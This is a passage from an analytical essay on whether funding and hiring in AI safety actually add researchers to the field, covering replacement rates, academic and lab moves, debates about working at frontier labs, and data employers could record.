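For both posts, p matters more than twice as much as any other variable. The earlier result that A is 1 regardless of p applies only when employers reopen and fill every post. The ranking depends partly on the ranges used. If r for senior posts could be as low as 0.1, r would matter more, but p would still matter most.

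Of the three, p is also the hardest to observe. Anyone can check whether a post is empty, and an old employer can say whether it hired a replacement, but p depends on what people would have done if the job hadn't existed.

### What added researchers would otherwise have done

Each added researcher has given up some other work, and A counts a former web developer and a former professor as the same gain.

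Hiring someone from AI capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, adds a person to the safety field and takes one from capabilities research. The loss to capabilities is probably tiny, because one person is about 0.005% of the 20,900 researchers and engineers in the Zeki data, and their employer will usually replace them, perhaps with someone slightly worse. A better reason to recruit these people is that they know how companies train frontier models, which few outsiders do.

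Counting a newly hired professor as one added researcher overstates the gain if the professor would otherwise have trained students who entered AI safety. Suppose a professor graduates one doctoral student a year, and one in four goes into AI safety. If the professor joins a lab and the university's replacement sends nobody into the field, then after eight years the field has gained one professor and lost two future researchers. The loss is much smaller for someone like Tsimerman, whose students were presumably mostly headed for mathematics. Professors whose students often enter the field tend to work on safety already, so hiring them doesn't add a researcher.

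About 70% of researchers who moved from academia to industry were still at companies five years later, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese article on the research summarized in the University of Chicago's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that young researchers leaving for established companies account for the rise in these moves. Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones, so universities lose people with decades of teaching ahead of them. Pay partly explains these moves. Since 2001, the top 1% of industry earnings have risen from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries have risen only from $301,000 to $392,000.

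In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that academics' moves to the labs may also harm the public, because society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. They describe colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas, and call the resulting concentration of knowledge the "Silicon Tower". A regulator that wants independent advice on a lab's safety claims can't easily get it from the lab's own staff. Both writers chose to stay in universities, so they have reason to think the choice matters, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives. It also applies to hires who aren't included in the headcount. Tiku reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs. Three universities each lost an independent expert, even though the hires added nobody to AI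 safety as defined here.

A funder can avoid much of this loss by paying professors to work on safety at their current universities, where they can keep teaching and don't need to be replaced. AISI's Alignment Project does something similar through its grants.

Hiring people from unrelated industries takes almost nothing away from the safety field. If a programmer leaves an online marketplace for METR, the marketplace loses someone whose work was worth to society roughly what the company was willing to pay for it. Neither AI research nor the supply of future safety researchers shrinks. These recruits may take longer to become useful than a capabilities researcher from an AI lab, so a funder who expects dangerous AI within two years might still prefer the researcher.

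### When a mover is worth more in the new post

A researcher who moves between employers adds nothing to the headcount, but the move may still be worth paying for. Its value depends on how much better the mover is than the next-best candidate for the new job, minus how much worse the replacement is at the old one.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth 10 at a lab, where a successor's would be worth 9. At an institute it would be worth 15, while the next-best candidate's would be worth 8. Moving gains 7 at the institute and loses 1 at the lab, a net gain of 6. If the next-best candidate would have been worth 14, the net gain is zero. And if the lab never replaces the researcher, the original gain of 6 becomes a loss of 3. (These invented numbers leave out whatever the next-best candidate does instead.)

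Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for AISI, argued in July 2026 that unique leadership posts in government and nonprofits are valuable. By the arithmetic above, a post is worth moving for when the next-best candidate is much worse, which is most likely when few applicants are qualified and no comparable job exists elsewhere. A large lab has many senior researchers who can cover for each other, but AISI has only one chief scientist, whose choices affect the work of more than 100 technical staff. AISI's slow search for research leaders is some evidence that the next-best candidates for such posts are much worse. For an ordinary research post with 20 suitable finalists, the next-best candidate is probably almost as good, so moving an established researcher into the post gains little.

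Barnes makes a related case against safety-minded people joining frontier labs. Many of them hope to change a lab's culture from inside, but Barnes told 80,000 Hours that most people who tried this gave up and left. Barnes also doubted that an introverted programmer who spends eight hours a day writing code is well placed to influence a company.

Barnes thought most alignment and interpretability research would be better done outside the labs too. Other companies adopt a method more readily if it doesn't come from a competitor, and lab security rules can make it hard to run open models, which anyone can download and study. Barnes considered it plausible that Redwood Research, with a handful of people, was producing about as much alignment research as all the major AI companies together, but admitted knowing Redwood's work better than theirs.

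The usual reply is that safety researchers need the newest models. Barnes argues that if each year's models make a researcher twice as productive as the last year's, this year's work is worth only half as much as next year's and a quarter as much as the following year's. Someone who needs the newest models should therefore care less about what they can do now, and instead prepare for later or work on evaluations that could give researchers more time at the critical point. But results also build on each other, and work on a method that takes three years to develop has to start before the best models exist. Barnes conceded that the argument is weaker if the most dangerous systems are already close, which matters more now because AI has advanced a great deal since the interview in February 2025.

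Barnes made exceptions for three kinds of people who might do well at a lab: those with a real talent for internal politics, those who put safety measures into the company's actual systems, and those who would report serious misconduct. But Barnes suspected that people who choose a lab for its pay and comfort are less likely to be whistleblowers. Barnes founded a nonprofit that competes with labs for staff, and so has an interest in the question.

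The second exception covers much of what defenders of lab work have in mind. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that some safety work benefits massively from a lab's models and infrastructure. Its examples are evaluating a lab's models against its own safety policy, building deliberately harmful models to test safety techniques on, and finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. The article by 爱范儿 reports that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs. Chandar and Frazier write that OpenAI's researchers have models months before the public does, and that the median researcher there uses AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Someone who moves from a nonprofit without such tools could become much more productive.

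Some safety jobs exist only at companies that train models. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, work that a nonprofit could only advise on. A safety measure that works cheaply in one company's products may also spread to its competitors. But Anthropic already employs a large share of the field's talent, and researchers who all work at one company may come to think alike.

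The evidence on how much researchers influence their employers is mixed. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. But in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes spending months trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. Turner appealed to the company's AI leaders and proposed a framework for such contracts, but Google signed anyway. The influence Curi describes probably depends on being very hard to replace, and most people a safety team hires are not.

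Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety-minded staff should quit because their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, though he accepts that insiders have far more information and resources. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. A safety researcher who leaves a lab for LawZero has only moved between employers, and if the lab doesn't replace them, the safety field stays the same size, with less safety work inside the company that needs it. A capabilities researcher who makes the same move adds a researcher to the field.

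So the kind of work matters more to a funder than the kind of employer. Moving someone into a lab could be worth a lot if they will run its monitoring systems, but probably not if they are leaving a nonprofit to do interpretability research there on models that anyone can download.

### What employers and funders should record

Employers could replace many of the guesses above by keeping five records for each post. They would cost little compared with the salary.

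Before making an offer, an employer should ask every finalist what they would most likely do if they didn't get the job, including where they expect to be working a year later. Once people have an offer, they may exaggerate their other offers to get a higher salary, and once they accept, they tend to justify their choice. Even before an offer, finalists will want to seem committed to AI safety, so too many will say they would stay in the field, which makes p look too low. To reduce this bias, somebody outside the hiring panel could collect the answers and withhold them until the panel has decided.

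Unlike candidates, employers know who else was available. In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers who else was in the final group, and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. 80,000 Hours said that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. That shows the service changed who got the job, but not whether the person was new to the field. Managers tend to exaggerate how much better their choice was, so they should rank the finalists and describe their fallback before making an offer.

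Estimating r requires finding out whether the mover's old post was refilled. The new employer, or a funder that supports both organisations, should ask the old employer after 6 months and again after 24. Many employers are still searching at 6 months, so counting every empty post as lost makes r too low. By 24 months, a growing organisation may have created a similar post that it would have created anyway, and counting that post as a replacement makes r too high. Organisations that have closed won't reply, and leaving them out raises r further. At a lab, a replacement should count only if they work on safety.

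Time to fill shows how often posts stay empty only if the records include failed searches. Suppose an employer opens ten posts, fills eight after three months and still has two open after a year. The average time to fill is three months, which leaves out the fifth of posts that are still empty. It's better to report the share of posts filled after 3, 6 and 12 months, counting withdrawn posts in the total. A short time to fill can also mean the employer accepted a weaker candidate. Thomas-Walters would also record how often employers advertise a post again and why managers think a search failed.

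Finally, employers should make the comparison with rejected finalists suggested earlier by finding out where those finalists are working after 6, 12 and 24 months. This comparison tends to overstate the job's effect, because the people hired were presumably stronger, but small differences between candidates may mean little. In one exercise that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, and one of the two strongest performers had started out below average.

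Following finalists for only six months would exaggerate the job's effect further, since some people, like the returning applicants to MATS, make several attempts to enter the field. Searching LinkedIn would understate the effect if people who left the field are harder to find. Whoever classifies the outcomes shouldn't know who got the job. As with fellowships, the comparison shows what happened to individuals rather than to the field.

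Applicants gave their details to apply for a job, so employers need their consent, or another documented legal basis, to study what happened to them afterwards. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough. Kairos is already building a consent-based database of programme participants and job applicants, which could hold much of this information.

Employers would also have to pool their data. With records for 20 hires, the margin of error on p could be about 22 percentage points either way, which would barely narrow the range of 0.3 to 0.7 for junior posts. With 100 hires, it would be about 10 points, enough to tell a job that usually adds a researcher from one that usually doesn't.
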